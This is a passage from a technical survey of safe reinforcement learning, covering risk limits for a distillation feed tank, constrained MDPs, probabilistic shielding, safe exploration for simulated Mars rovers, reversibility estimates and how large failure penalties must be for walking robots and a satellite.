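With a ceiling of 0.001 on the probability of harm, the agent can keep the outflow steady. With a ceiling of 0.00025, it has to react to an early surge, and with 0.0001 it has to make room in the tank in advance. Varying the weight ξ produces the same three policies. Making room in advance scores best when ξ is below about 0.0002, reacting to an early surge from there to about 0.005, and keeping the outflow steady above that.

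### The tank upstream of a distillation column

The tank in the paper collects streams that vary at random and feeds a distillation column. The column separates a liquid mixture and works best with a steady supply. The controller should keep the outflow near a target rate and the tank's level within its permitted range. In a harder version of the task, the concentrations in the tank must also stay within limits.

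Other researchers had already used mathematical optimisation to solve a version of this problem with a required probability of staying within the limits, but they needed restrictive assumptions about the model. According to Geibel and Wysotzki, learning still works when some of those assumptions are relaxed. Measuring risk also helps when some risk is unavoidable, because an engineer can then compare, for example, a policy with a risk of 0.05 to one with a risk of 0.10 and decide whether the second policy's smoother outflow is worth the extra risk.

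The limit on risk applies to the final policy, not to the agent's behavior while it learns. If the true risk is 0.001, an agent that estimates risk by counting failures needs about 10,000 runs to see ten failures, which is acceptable in a simulator but rarely in a plant. The algorithm is also a heuristic, so it is not guaranteed to find a policy within the limit even if one exists.

García and Fernández classify the method under weighted sums of return and risk, separately from methods that impose a constraint. The distinction matters because a weighted sum can miss the best permitted policy. Suppose three policies have values of 0, 4 and 10 and risks of 0, 0.05 and 0.10, and the risk limit is 0.06. The middle policy is the best one allowed, but it beats the cautious one only if ξ is above 0.0125 and beats the risky one only if ξ is below about 0.0083, so no weight selects it. The algorithm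 would instead choose the cautious policy, with a value of 0.

An agent allowed to choose its policy at random can do better than all three. If it follows the risky policy in 60 per cent of runs and the cautious one in the rest, its risk is exactly 0.06 and its expected value is 6. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives a similar example in which the best permitted policy takes a risky and a harmless action with equal probability. A filter that blocks every risky action would rule out that policy. Plant operators might still object to choosing policies at random, because 60 per cent of the runs in the tank example would have a risk of 0.10, well above the ceiling.

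### A budget for the whole run or a limit on each step

A constrained Markov decision process is a Markov decision process with a separate cost and a budget for that cost. In the standard form, the agent maximises its expected total reward while keeping its expected total cost at or below the budget, usually with both totals discounted. The feed tank is a special case in which the cost can occur only once per run.

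If a run continues after a failure, a limit on expected cost (here, the expected number of unsafe steps) is no longer the same as a limit on the probability of harm. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) works out how the two relate. The probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so a tight enough limit on the expected number also limits the probability. But a limit on the probability does not ensure the same limit on the expected number. If one run in a hundred goes wrong and then stays unsafe for ten steps, the probability of harm is 0.01 but the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.1. A limit of 0.05 on the probability would permit this policy, while a limit of 0.05 on the expected number would not. A limit of one expected unsafe step per run is too loose to limit the probability,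 because it permits a policy that is certain to cause harm once in every run.

Averaging can also hide a single very unsafe step. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, object that under a budget for the whole run, low-cost steps can offset a high-cost one. If four steps have costs of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1, and any cost above 0.5 is unsafe, the total of 1.3 is below the budget of 2 (four times 0.5), even though the last step has the highest possible cost. Xiong and colleagues count only the amount by which each step's cost exceeds 0.5. That amount is 0.5 here, and the low-cost steps can't reduce it.

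A limit on the probability of harm at each step can allow a much higher probability of harm over a whole run. If each of 100 steps has a 1 per cent chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 63 per cent. A designer who does not know how the failures are related must limit the chance to 0.01 per cent per step to guarantee that it does not exceed 1 per cent for the whole run.

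### Working backwards from the unsafe states

Xiong and colleagues take the strict view that a policy is acceptable only if it has no chance of reaching an unsafe state during a run. For this the agent has to recognise "potentially unsafe" states, which look harmless but from which no action can rule out harm. They are the supercritical states of the turbine paper with a limit on the number of steps. The computation starts at the last step H, where the set U(H) contains just the unsafe states, and works backwards:

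U(h) = U(h+1) ∪ { s : every action in s has at least one possible next state in U(h+1) }

An action is safe at step h if none of its possible next states is in U(h+1).

In the toy tank, levels below 1 or above 4 are unsafe. With one step to go, a level of 4 is potentially unsafe, because a surge causes an overflow even if the controller lets out 2 units. With two steps to go, a level of 3 is also potentially unsafe, because a surge would raise the tank to 4 with one step left. At a level of 2, the controller can still let out 2 units and reach 1 or 3, both safe with one step left.

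With three steps to go, no safe level remains. From level 2, a surge leads to at least level 3, which is potentially unsafe with two steps left. From level 1, the controller can let out only 1 unit, because letting out more would run the tank dry if no surge came. If a surge does come, the tank again reaches level 3.

The set of potentially unsafe states does not reveal how much danger there is. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compute the lowest achievable probability of harm from each state, which they call β:

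β(s) = 1 if s is unsafe; otherwise β(s) = minₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · β(s′)

For the toy tank, with a limited number of steps to go, it gives these values:

| Level | One step to go | Two steps to go | Three steps to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.000001 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.000001 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0101 |

Every entry above zero marks a potentially unsafe state. When three steps remain, the strict rule treats levels 2 and 4 alike, although level 4 is about ten thousand times as dangerous. If the controller acts well, a tank at level 2 can overflow only if three surges occur in a row.

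In a state that it classifies as potentially unsafe, the algorithm of Xiong and colleagues takes the action with the highest value, regardless of safety. In the toy tank with 2 units and three steps to go, that rule would let out 1 unit, with a risk of about 0.0002, some two hundred times the minimum. Their theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes a starting state from which a policy with no risk exists. That assumption may well fail in a noisy plant.

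### What the agent has to learn by being harmed

The recursion requires a list of possible next states. If the agent has to discover these states, Xiong and colleagues let it start by assuming that no action leads anywhere dangerous. When an action has a result the agent has not seen before, it adds that result to the list and recomputes the potentially unsafe states. The turbine agent, by contrast, rejected an untried action unless its predicted outcome was acceptable. In the toy tank, an agent that had released 1 unit at a level of 4 a hundred times would still have a 37 per cent chance of never having seen the surge that makes this action dangerous.

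They measure the harm done while learning as the total violation, the sum of the excess costs over all steps. With S states, A actions, H steps per run and T steps altogether, it is at most of the order of

√(S·T) + S²·A·H²

with high probability, leaving out logarithmic factors. The second term comes from surprises. There are at most S²·A·H combinations of step, state, action and next state, each can surprise the agent once, and one surprise can spoil at most the H steps of a run. The first term comes from noise in the cost signal. It grows more slowly than T, so the average violation per step shrinks towards zero. If the cost of every unsafe state is clearly above the threshold, the total stops growing with √T altogether.

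Some violation is unavoidable here, because the agent knows nothing about its surroundings at the start. Xiong and colleagues also prove that any algorithm that learns to earn near-optimal rewards must, in some environments, incur a violation of the order of √(S·T). Their own method's violation is therefore close to the lowest possible for such an algorithm.

The guarantee is meaningful over many runs but can be empty over fewer. In the experiment, the agent completed 20,000 runs on a grid with 25 states and four actions. With H steps per run, the surprise term is 2,500·H², while there are 20,000·H steps in total and each can add at most 1 to the violation. For runs of eight steps or more, the bound therefore permits a violation at every step. The agent did far better than the bound requires, and its rewards approached the best that a safe policy can earn. The methods with a budget for the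 whole run instead settled on policies with a low expected violation.

### Spending a small allowance of risk

Recent work tries to keep the probability of harm under its limit during learning as well. *Probabilistic Shielding* does this by attaching a risk allowance to each state. When the agent acts, it gives each possible next state a new allowance. The probability-weighted average of the new allowances may not exceed the old one, and no state may receive less than its β. If an action cannot meet both conditions, the agent may use it only by mixing it with a safer one.

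Suppose the toy tank holds 2 units with three steps to go. No action is safe under the strict rule, but with an allowance of 0.0002 the agent can let out 1 unit. A surge, which has probability 0.01, would then take the tank to 4 units, where the agent needs an allowance of at least 0.01. Covering that case uses 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the original allowance. The agent can assign the remaining 0.0001 to the case without a surge, which is just enough to let out 1 unit again at the next step.

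With this method, the limit on the probability of harm holds from the first training run. In tests with limits between 0.001 and 0.05, the agents stayed within them throughout, including in a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 states. They learned somewhat more slowly than an unrestricted agent, and much more slowly where the direct route to the goal was risky. The designer has to know the transition probabilities that matter for safety, or the agent has to learn them beforehand, possibly by causing harm.

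*ProSh* removes that requirement and has the agent learn to estimate the lowest achievable cost during training. The allowance then covers expected cost, and the limit on that cost is only as good as the estimate. The guarantee is weakest early in training, when the agent has little experience, but even then the method caused markedly fewer violations in the experiments.

Mestres and colleagues limit how much the policy can change at each update. If the first policy is safe, then with high probability the violation of the safety constraint stays below a bound throughout training. The bound shrinks as the agent collects more runs per update and as its estimates become less biased. They used the method to train a humanoid robot to walk, squat and crawl, and a small drone to avoid obstacles. Limiting the probability of harm directly tended to stall learning, possibly because a signal that records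 only whether a whole run was safe carries little information. They replaced it with a cost at each step that also rises as the robot nears the edge of the safe region. They acknowledge that the experiments did not meet some of the theorem's assumptions, including the required number of runs. All training took place in simulation, and the real robots ran only the finished policies.

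## A Mars rover: unsafe as unable to return

Every definition so far depends on somebody deciding what counts as harm, whether through a reward threshold, a cost or a list of unsafe states. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, avoid this by defining exploration as safe if the agent can still get back to where it started with at least a chosen probability. They compare this to how people learn, such as skiers who avoid slopes that lead into a valley with no lift, and novice pilots who keep a model helicopter low enough to land safely if the engine is shut off.

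A Markov decision process is ergodic if, for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second. Most exploration methods with proofs assume ergodicity, but physical systems rarely satisfy it. A crashed helicopter cannot take off again, and a rover at the bottom of a steep crater cannot climb out. When the assumption fails, the proofs no longer apply, and the agent may also explore badly, since a stranded rover learns very little more.

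### The probability of getting home

The rover does not know the terrain in advance. It has a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible terrains and so over the possible results of each action. It explores with an outbound policy until its operators recall it at a random time T, and then switches to a return policy. The outbound policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

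E[ P(the rover reaches home from S_T) ] ≥ δ

S_T is the rover's state when the recall comes. E averages over the uncertain terrain, the recall time and any chance events on the way out. The recall comes with probability 1 − γ at each step. Moldovan and Abbeel used γ = 0.999 for Mars, so the recall comes after about 1,000 steps on average. They let the user choose δ because the rover nearly always has some small chance of getting stuck, and requiring certainty would rule out most exploration.

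They considered three simpler definitions and found a counterexample to each. One labels states or actions as safe or unsafe, as the turbine definitions do. Suppose each crossing of an icy slope carries a 1 per cent chance of sliding into a pit. A policy that crosses once may be safe while one that crosses a hundred times is not, because the risk accumulates. Both policies cross the same slope, so the label has to apply to the policy.

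Another approach is to require only that a way back exists, but this fails if the rover doesn't know which way that is. If a basin has two tracks out, one leading home and the other over a cliff, a way home certainly exists, but a rover that can't tell the tracks apart has only an even chance of taking it.

The third is to plan with the average of all the terrains that the rover considers possible. In one of the paper's examples, the rover can easily move east, but the way back leads through a square of unknown height. Four of the five possible heights let the rover through and the fifth blocks it, so the true chance of getting back is 0.8. A planner that uses averages treats every attempt as a fresh draw with a 0.8 chance of success. If v is the chance of getting back eventually, then

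v = 0.8 + 0.2·v, so v = 1

The planner calculates that return is certain because it assumes that a rover that fails can try again. But a square that is too high will still be too high on the next attempt. Moldovan and Abbeel raise a similar objection to Hans and colleagues' method, which relies on the best estimate of what an action will do and ignores the uncertainty in that estimate.

### A stricter rule that a computer can check

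Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general. The problem is therefore at least as hard as a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case.

The proof turns a logic problem called 3SAT into a map. Solving 3SAT means finding true-or-false values for a set of variables that satisfy every clause in a list. Each clause offers three conditions, such as "A is true" or "B is false", and at least one must hold. On the map, the way home passes through one crossing per clause, and each crossing has three gates, one for each condition. A gate is open only if its condition holds, and the rover does not know the variables' values. A route that needs A to be true at one crossing and false at another can never be open. The rover therefore has some chance of getting home only if the logic problem has a solution, and anyone who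 could always check the rover's safety quickly could also solve 3SAT quickly.

The method replaces this rule with a stricter one that a computer can check efficiently. It plans with the average probabilities after all, but subtracts a correction for uncertainty at every step:

σ(s, a) = Σ E[ min(0, P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a)) ]

Here P is the transition probability in one possible terrain, p is its average over all of them, and the sum runs over the possible next states. If the rover already knows what an action does, P and p are equal and the correction is zero. If a move either always works or never works, and the rover gives the first possibility a probability p, the correction is −2p(1 − p). For the square of unknown height it is −2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.32, and the calculation becomes

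v = 0.8 − 0.32 + 0.2·v, so v = 0.6

In this example, the method doubles the probability of getting stuck from 0.2 to 0.4, so it estimates the chance of getting back as 0.6 instead of the true 0.8. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that this kind of estimate is never too high, so any policy that passes the stricter test also meets the original constraint. But some safe policies fail the test. With δ set at 0.7, the rover would not move east, even though its true chance of getting back is above that threshold.

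The agent plans in two stages. It first finds the return policy with the highest corrected chance of getting home, v(s), from every state. It then looks for the outbound policy that learns the most while satisfying

E[ Σ γᵗ · ( (1 − γ)·v(sₜ) + γ·σ(sₜ, aₜ) ) ] ≥ δ

This is a constrained Markov decision process like the one for the feed tank, except that the constraint is on the chance of return instead of a cost. To encourage exploration, the designer adds a reward bonus for actions whose results are poorly known.

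After each step the agent updates its belief and plans again, with its current state as the new home. The safety level δ therefore applies to each plan separately, so a rover with δ = 0.98 does not necessarily have a 98 per cent chance of still being able to return after thousands of steps.

### Cliffs and craters

Moldovan and Abbeel first tested the method on grids in which every square has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can drop any distance but can climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of the squares around it. An ordinary explorer, driven only by the bonus, often dropped into places it could not leave. The safe explorer could refuse a move because it saw no way back, then make that move once it had seen more of the map. On randomly generated grids, the agent explored a larger share of the map with the safety constraint than without it.

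A Mars rover might need to plan its own route because instructions from Earth take more than a quarter of an hour to arrive. The Mars experiment used satellite height data for an area of 2 by 1 kilometres, divided into squares of 20 metres. The simulated rover could drive up slopes of at most 5 degrees and down slopes of at most 45 degrees. Each run had 15,000 steps. The table gives the fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the height map, so a larger number means the rover learned more.

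| Safety level δ | Fall in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No safety constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The rover without a safety constraint soon got stuck in a crater, so even the most cautious of the others learned more than twice as much. A rover that planned with the average terrain and no correction did as badly as the unconstrained one, although its nominal safety level was 0.98. This is the same error as in the unknown square example, but on a real landscape. A safety level of 1 was not achievable.

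Among the constrained rovers, those with a lower safety level learned more. The results do not establish that 0.70 is the best setting, because they are single figures from one area and do not show how often a rover at that setting would strand itself.

### Safe, reachable and returnable

A rover can damage itself and still be able to return. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) therefore combines returnability with a threshold, h, on a safety feature, which is a quantity the agent can measure. This threshold resembles the turbine's reward threshold τ, but it applies to a physical quantity instead of a reward that mixes benefits with harm.

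In Turchetta and colleagues' rover experiment, the safety feature of a move is the height of the current square minus the height of the next one. The squares are 1 metre wide. The rover can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but they set the limit at 25 degrees to leave a margin. Any climb of more than about 0.47 metres between neighbouring squares is then unsafe, so the safety threshold h is −0.47.

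The rover has to judge a move before making it. For this it uses a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, in this case over possible height maps. Because the model assumes that nearby squares have similar heights, a measurement at one square also narrows down the heights around it. For each move the model gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for the safety feature (this σ is unrelated to the correction above), and from these an interval that should contain the true value:

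μ ± √β · σ

A larger β makes the rover more cautious. A move passes only if the lower end of the interval is at or above h. Suppose the predicted climb is 0.30 metres and β is 2. With a standard deviation of 0.15 metres, the lower end is −0.51 and the move fails. If further measurements nearby reduce the standard deviation to 0.05, the lower end rises to −0.37 and the move passes.

The algorithm, called SafeMDP, starts from a small set of states known to be safe and enlarges it in rounds. A new state joins the set if it meets three conditions:

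- The safety feature is above the threshold with high confidence.
- The rover can reach the state in one step from the existing set.
- The rover can get back to the existing set, in any number of steps, without leaving the states that pass the threshold.

The algorithm checks the third condition by working backwards. It starts with the existing set, adds every state above the threshold from which one action leads into the set, and repeats this until there are no more states to add. It never adds a crater floor if every way out is too steep.

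The rover considers only "expanders", which are safe states where a favourable measurement could add new states to the safe set. This excludes states deep inside the set. The rover drives to the most uncertain expander by the shortest safe path, takes a measurement and updates its model.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability chosen in advance, the rover never violates the threshold and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, up to a set accuracy. Unlike the turbine agent, it needs no backup policy. The proof requires that the safety feature varies smoothly and that the results of the rover's moves are known and certain, so the only uncertainty is in the safety feature. Limiting the uncertainty in this way also reduces the computation, because the algorithm, unlike Moldovan and Abbeel's, does not have to solve a large optimisation problem at each step.

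### One patch of Mars, five explorers

The SafeMDP experiment used height data for an area of 120 by 70 metres, at the same coordinates as Moldovan and Abbeel's experiment. The area contains a hill the rover cannot climb and a crater it cannot leave. Each method ran for 525 rounds or until it first attempted an unsafe action.

| Method | What happened |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80 per cent of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater |
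| No return requirement | Soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target |
| No safety threshold | Crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe action |
| Random actions | Attempted an unsafe action after some exploration |
| No preference for expanders | Stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area |

The second and third rows show why the rover needs both requirements. A rover with only the threshold never attempts a steep climb, but it can drive into a place where every way out is a steep climb. A rover with only the return requirement relies on a model of its movements that treats Mars as flat. Under that model, it can return from anywhere, so the requirement excludes nothing.

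The experiment does not test the guarantee, because it used a much smaller β than the proof requires. In the proof, β grows with the number of measurements, and for a 5 per cent chance of failure the formula gives values in the thousands from the start. The intervals would then be dozens of standard deviations wide, and the rover would hardly move. Turchetta and colleagues fixed β at 2, a value meant to give safety in each round rather than over the whole run. They also had to tune the model's settings to get both safety and good exploration. The rover stayed safe in the experiment, which covered only one small area.

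### Where return and damage come apart

The threshold in this experiment restricts only climbing. A vertical drop of ten metres has a safety feature of +10, far above h. If a gentle ramp led from the bottom back to the top, the drop would meet all three conditions, although it would wreck a real rover. Moldovan and Abbeel's limit of 45 degrees on descents would have ruled it out. Requiring that the rover be able to return prevents such a fall only if the model includes the damage.

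Suppose a slope leads down into a wide, flat valley that the rover cannot leave. Nothing in the valley can hurt it. By the turbine definitions, driving in is safe, because no reward there falls below τ. By returnability, it is unsafe at any δ if the recall is sure to come after the descent. The better verdict depends on the rover's purpose. Nobody expects a Mars rover to return to Earth, and if the valley holds the most interesting rocks, the returnability rule would keep the mission from its best results. If those rocks might be elsewhere, driving in could stop the rover from reaching them, even though it would be undamaged.

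In the opposite case, the rover drives in a loop that uses up fuel. If the state records only its position, every lap counts as safe because the rover ends where it began, and it could go on until the tank is empty. Adding the fuel level to the state would make every move unsafe, because no lap would return to exactly the same state. One solution is to define home as a set of states, such as "at the base with at least half a tank". Somebody then has to decide how much fuel loss is acceptable, which is the kind of judgement about harm that returnability was meant to avoid.

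In Turchetta and colleagues' version, being able to return is a stricter requirement than being able to avoid failure. If the rover can stay safely in its starting set forever, it can also avoid harm from any state that allows a safe return to that set, so all such states belong to the viability kernel. The harmless valley also belongs to the viability kernel, but the rover cannot return from it.

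Moldovan and Abbeel thought returnability suited only some tasks. In an earlier workshop paper, also called *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, they recommend it for a robot that crawls through earthquake rubble. They suggest a minimum expected reward for a chemical plant that must stay profitable while it experiments and, for a helicopter, a set of safe states that experienced pilots specify. The 2012 method can impose several such constraints at once.

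### Learning what can be undone

Both methods need a model of how the agent moves. Grinsztajn and colleagues, in *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), instead try to learn from experience alone which actions the agent can reverse. They train a classifier to predict which of two events in the agent's history came first. If the rover is always on the crater's rim before it is on the floor, the descent is probably irreversible, but if the two orders are equally common, the rover can probably go both ways. Nobody has to label the pairs, because the history already contains their order.

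This measures the order in which the agent happened to visit states, which is not quite the same as whether it could have gone back. A rover that has driven only one clockwise lap of a circular track has always visited the north side before the east side, so a classifier could mistake the easy drive between them for a one-way trip. *Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) raises this dependence on the agent's habits as a weakness. PAINT, a related method from *When to Ask for Help* (2022), also trains a reversibility classifier but applies it to the agent's current state, to detect that the agent may already be stuck.

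Sorstkins and colleagues use a simpler measure. For each state and action, their agent keeps a running estimate, Φ, of how often it returns to that state within K steps of taking the action. They reduce the reward for actions with a low Φ. They also add rollback, which puts the agent back in its previous state when an action turns out much worse than expected.

One of their tests was CliffWalking, a standard grid in which each step costs 1 point and stepping off a cliff costs 100 and sends the agent back to the start. The results are averages over 100,000 attempts:

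| Agent | Falls per attempt |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 2.209 |
| Penalty for low Φ only | 2.378 |
| Rollback only | 0.004 |
| Penalty and rollback | 0.004 |

Rollback accounts for the whole improvement, and the reversibility penalty on its own made results slightly worse. CliffWalking is a poor test of reversibility because a fall only sends the agent back to the start, and it can walk to the cliff edge again. Like the loop that uses fuel, a fall is undesirable but reversible. Sorstkins and colleagues suggest that frequent resets distort the reversibility estimate.

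Rollback also does not stop the agent from trying harmful actions, because the agent decides whether to go back only after it has acted and seen the reward and the next state. In a second test, a simulated taxi, ordinary Q-learning made about 110 illegal pick-ups or drop-offs per attempt. With penalty and rollback, the number fell to 0.07, but the agent used about 112 rollbacks per attempt, so it seems to have kept making nearly as many bad moves, which the simulator then undid.

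This is useful when the previous state can be fully restored, as in a simulator or after some actions by software agents. Sorstkins and colleagues acknowledge that restoring it can be difficult in real systems. A rover cannot undo driving into a crater, so it has to predict the danger before it moves.

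## Simulated walking robots: how large the penalty for failure must be

Designers often take a simpler approach than any of these methods, giving the agent a large negative reward (a penalty) whenever it fails and letting it maximise its total reward as usual. The car in the first example learned about the wall this way, but with a discount factor of 0.1, its penalty of 100 was too small to stop it from accelerating at 40 metres. Any penalty above about 320 would have been enough in that position.

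Walking robots raise the same question, because a robot that has already lost its balance may still earn reward for moving forward. Designers usually set the size of the penalty for failure by trial and error, but it can be calculated under certain assumptions.

### Deriving the smallest penalty

Thomas and colleagues assume that each action has only one possible result. They call a state irrecoverable if every sequence of actions from it leads to a safety violation, such as a fall. Under this assumption, irrecoverable states are the same as the turbine paper's supercritical states. An action is unsafe if it leads to a violation or to an irrecoverable state. They also assume that a violation always occurs within H* steps of entering an irrecoverable state.

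They then change the decision problem so that an agent that enters a violating state stays there and receives −C at every step. All other rewards lie between r_min and r_max. C must be large enough that every safe action is worth more than every unsafe one.

At best, an unsafe action earns the highest reward for H* steps and −C for ever after:

r_max·(1 + γ + … + γ^(H*−1)) − C·(γ^H* + γ^(H*+1) + …) = [ r_max·(1 − γ^H*) − C·γ^H* ] / (1 − γ)

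After a safe action, the agent can avoid failure for ever, so at worst it earns the lowest reward at every step:

r_min / (1 − γ)

The best unsafe result must be below the worst safe one. Multiplying both by 1 − γ gives

r_max·(1 − γ^H*) − C·γ^H* < r_min

Moving the term with C to the other side gives

C·γ^H* > r_max − r_min − r_max·γ^H*

and dividing by γ^H* gives the condition

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max

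The table shows the smallest C for rewards between 0 and 1.

| Steps to failure H* | Smallest C, γ = 0.99 | The same as one single penalty, γ = 0.99 | Smallest C, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 | 1.87 |
| 50 | 0.65 | 65 | 193 |
| 100 | 1.73 | 173 | about 37,600 |
| 500 | 151 | about 15,100 | about 8 × 10²² |

The values of C in the second column look small because the agent incurs a penalty of C at every step after the failure. With γ = 0.99, these penalties add up to a single penalty of 100 times C at the moment of failure. For a failure ten steps away, that single penalty is about 11. Its present discounted value is 9.6, which just cancels the most reward the agent could collect before failing.

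The condition also depends on where the range of rewards lies. If rewards run from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, C must exceed 1.11 for ten steps. If C stayed at 0.11, the robot could learn to fall, since it might receive −1 per step for staying upright but only −0.11 for lying on the ground.

The exponent in the formula should be H* + 1, because H* counts steps from the arrival in the irrecoverable state and leaves out the unsafe action that leads there. This correction raises the smallest C from 0.106 to 0.117 when H* is 10.

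### Falling in imagination

An agent that knew the exact value of every action under this penalty would never take an unsafe one. But a learning agent has only a model, which may be wrong. Thomas and colleagues first consider a model that predicts a set of possible next states, always including the true one. The agent plans for the worst state in each set, which gives a lower bound on the value of every action. Any action whose lower bound is at least r_min/(1 − γ) must be safe, because every unsafe action is worth less. In unfamiliar states, the sets may be so large that no action meets this threshold.

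Their practical algorithm, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization, begins with some data from random actions and then repeats a cycle:

1. The agent runs one episode with its current policy.
2. It retrains several neural networks to predict the next state and the reward.
3. It recalculates C from the lowest and highest rewards it has seen.
4. It starts from recorded states and simulates the next ten steps with the networks.
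5. It updates its value estimates and its policy on a mixture of one part real to nine parts simulated data.

So the robot can learn from falls that happen only in its model. In step 5, the algorithm averages the networks' predictions instead of using the worst one, because planning for the worst made the agent too cautious to explore. The proof therefore doesn't cover the version used in the experiments.

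Thomas and colleagues tested it on four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "cheetah", a four-legged ant and a humanoid. Each earned reward for moving forward, minus a small amount for effort. An episode ended when the robot fell over or, for the cheetah, when its head touched the ground. The hopper, ant and humanoid simulations normally include a bonus for staying upright, which they removed because it already rewards safety.

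The experiments compared the new algorithm with the same learner without a penalty, that learner with the usual bonus added, and four methods that use no model. One of the four hands control to a recovery policy when it predicts danger, and the others restrict or penalise the estimated risk. Averaged over five runs, the new algorithm earned similar or better rewards than these four methods, with a fraction of their violations. The learner without a penalty also learned quickly but fell more often.

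The robots still fell during training, as expected of an agent that starts with random actions and an untrained model. The calculation of C also assumes that a fall always follows within ten steps, which the experiments don't establish.

### Why a larger penalty does no harm in theory

A penalty that keeps the robot upright might still make it walk worse. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) ask when the best policy under a penalty is both safe and as good at the task as any safe policy can be. They also assume that actions have deterministic results. The viability kernel is the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure for ever. Outside it, they assume, the agent fails within a fixed time. The agent receives the penalty once, when it fails, and the run ends.

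Their theorem shows that every optimal policy has both properties once the penalty exceeds some finite value p*. Outside the kernel, the agent is certain to incur the penalty before long, so raising it lowers the values there without limit. Inside the kernel, the agent can always avoid failing, so the values cannot drop below a certain floor. Once the penalty is large enough, even the best result of leaving the kernel is worse than the worst result of staying. The best policy inside the kernel then never fails, so increasing the penalty further changes nothing there.

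A robot on a shelf shows how p* depends on time. The robot can drive to the far end, or it can drive off the edge, fall for T seconds and break. A badly designed reward gives it −1 per second on the shelf, +1 per second in the air and 0 at the far end. If it needs 5 seconds to cross the shelf, and a reward t seconds away counts for e^(−t/D), the smallest safe penalty is

p* = D·(2 − e^(−5/D))·e^(T/D) − D

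| Time scale of discounting D | Duration of the fall T | Smallest safe penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1 s | 4.4 |
| 1 s | 3 s | 39 |
| 1 s | 5 s | 295 |
| 0.2 s | 1 s | 59 |
| 10 s | 1 s | 5.4 |

A long fall requires a huge penalty because the agent discounts the impact and benefits from the time in the air. A more far-sighted agent usually needs a smaller penalty. Beyond a certain point, though, the penalty has to rise again, because such an agent also gives more weight to the seconds at −1 on the way to the far end. Massiani and colleagues advise designers to penalise the earliest sign of unavoidable failure. If the designer ended the run and applied the penalty at the edge of the shelf instead of on the floor, 1 would be enough, even for the 5-second fall.

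Their numerical example is a simplified satellite with a weak thruster that must stay between distances of 1 and 15 from a planet and should settle at 10. The discount factor is 0.6. If the agent receives a reward only for resting exactly at the target, any failure penalty above zero is enough. The agent hardly ever receives such a reward, which makes it hard to learn from, so a designer might instead give a reward of 1 whenever the distance is between 9 and 11. A satellite that can no longer be saved then still earns reward as it speeds through this band on its way out of range, and the penalty has to be 111. Discounted over nine steps, a penalty of 111 is worth only about 1.1, barely more than one step's reward. Another version penalises high speeds and thruster use, even in states from which the satellite can recover. This lowers the rewards in safe states and raises the necessary penalty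 to 136.

### A threshold on value instead of reward

Massiani and colleagues prove that, if the penalty for failure is large enough, a threshold can separate the states from which failure can still be avoided (the viability kernel) from all others. Every state in the kernel has a value at or above the threshold, and every state outside it has a lower value. This threshold applies to a state's value, which includes future rewards, while the one in the turbine paper applies to the immediate reward.

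Suppose the agent has no task, and every reward is 0 except for a penalty of 1 for failure. A state in the kernel has a value of 0, because the agent can avoid failure forever from there, and every other state has a negative value. In the car example with γ = 0.9, the starting position at 40 metres has a value of 0. The position after accelerating has a value of −0.9, because the car will unavoidably crash between one and two seconds later. A threshold at 0 therefore separates this state from the safe starting position, although the car is still 22.5 metres from the wall.

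Task rewards make the threshold harder to choose. For the satellite without a task, any threshold above −0.0054 and up to 0 gives the right set of states. In the version that penalises speed, the threshold must lie between −4.54 and −4.53. A threshold of 0 would give a smaller set in that version, and the satellite might not be able to stay inside it.

The turbine paper's equation for the lowest future reward also identifies states from which failure is unavoidable, but it needs its own learning rule. Massiani and colleagues use ordinary discounted totals, so standard reinforcement learning methods can estimate the values. However, with a window 0.01 wide, a small error in those estimates can misclassify a state.

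### Penalties fail when some risk is acceptable

The theorem applies when the agent must never fail. If the designer allows a small risk, as in a constrained Markov decision process with a budget for harm, Massiani and colleagues show that a penalty may not lead to the right policy. In their counterexample, an agent in a safe state can stay put, which earns nothing, or take a risky action. The risky action leads to failure and a reward of 1 one step later, and the penalty comes a step after that. With γ = 0.1, the discounted reward is 0.1 and the discounted penalty is 0.01 times its original size.

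The designer allows a risk of 0.01, and this risk is discounted too, so a failure one step away counts for 0.1. If θ is the probability of the risky action, the limit is 0.1·θ ≤ 0.01. The best permitted policy therefore takes the risky action with probability 0.1. An agent that maximises reward minus penalty gets a score of

θ·(0.1 − 0.01 × penalty)

| Penalty | Score | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
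| 5 | 0.05·θ | Always takes the risky action, at ten times the allowed risk |
| 10 | 0 | Has no reason to prefer any θ to another |
| 20 | −0.1·θ | Never takes the risky action and earns nothing |

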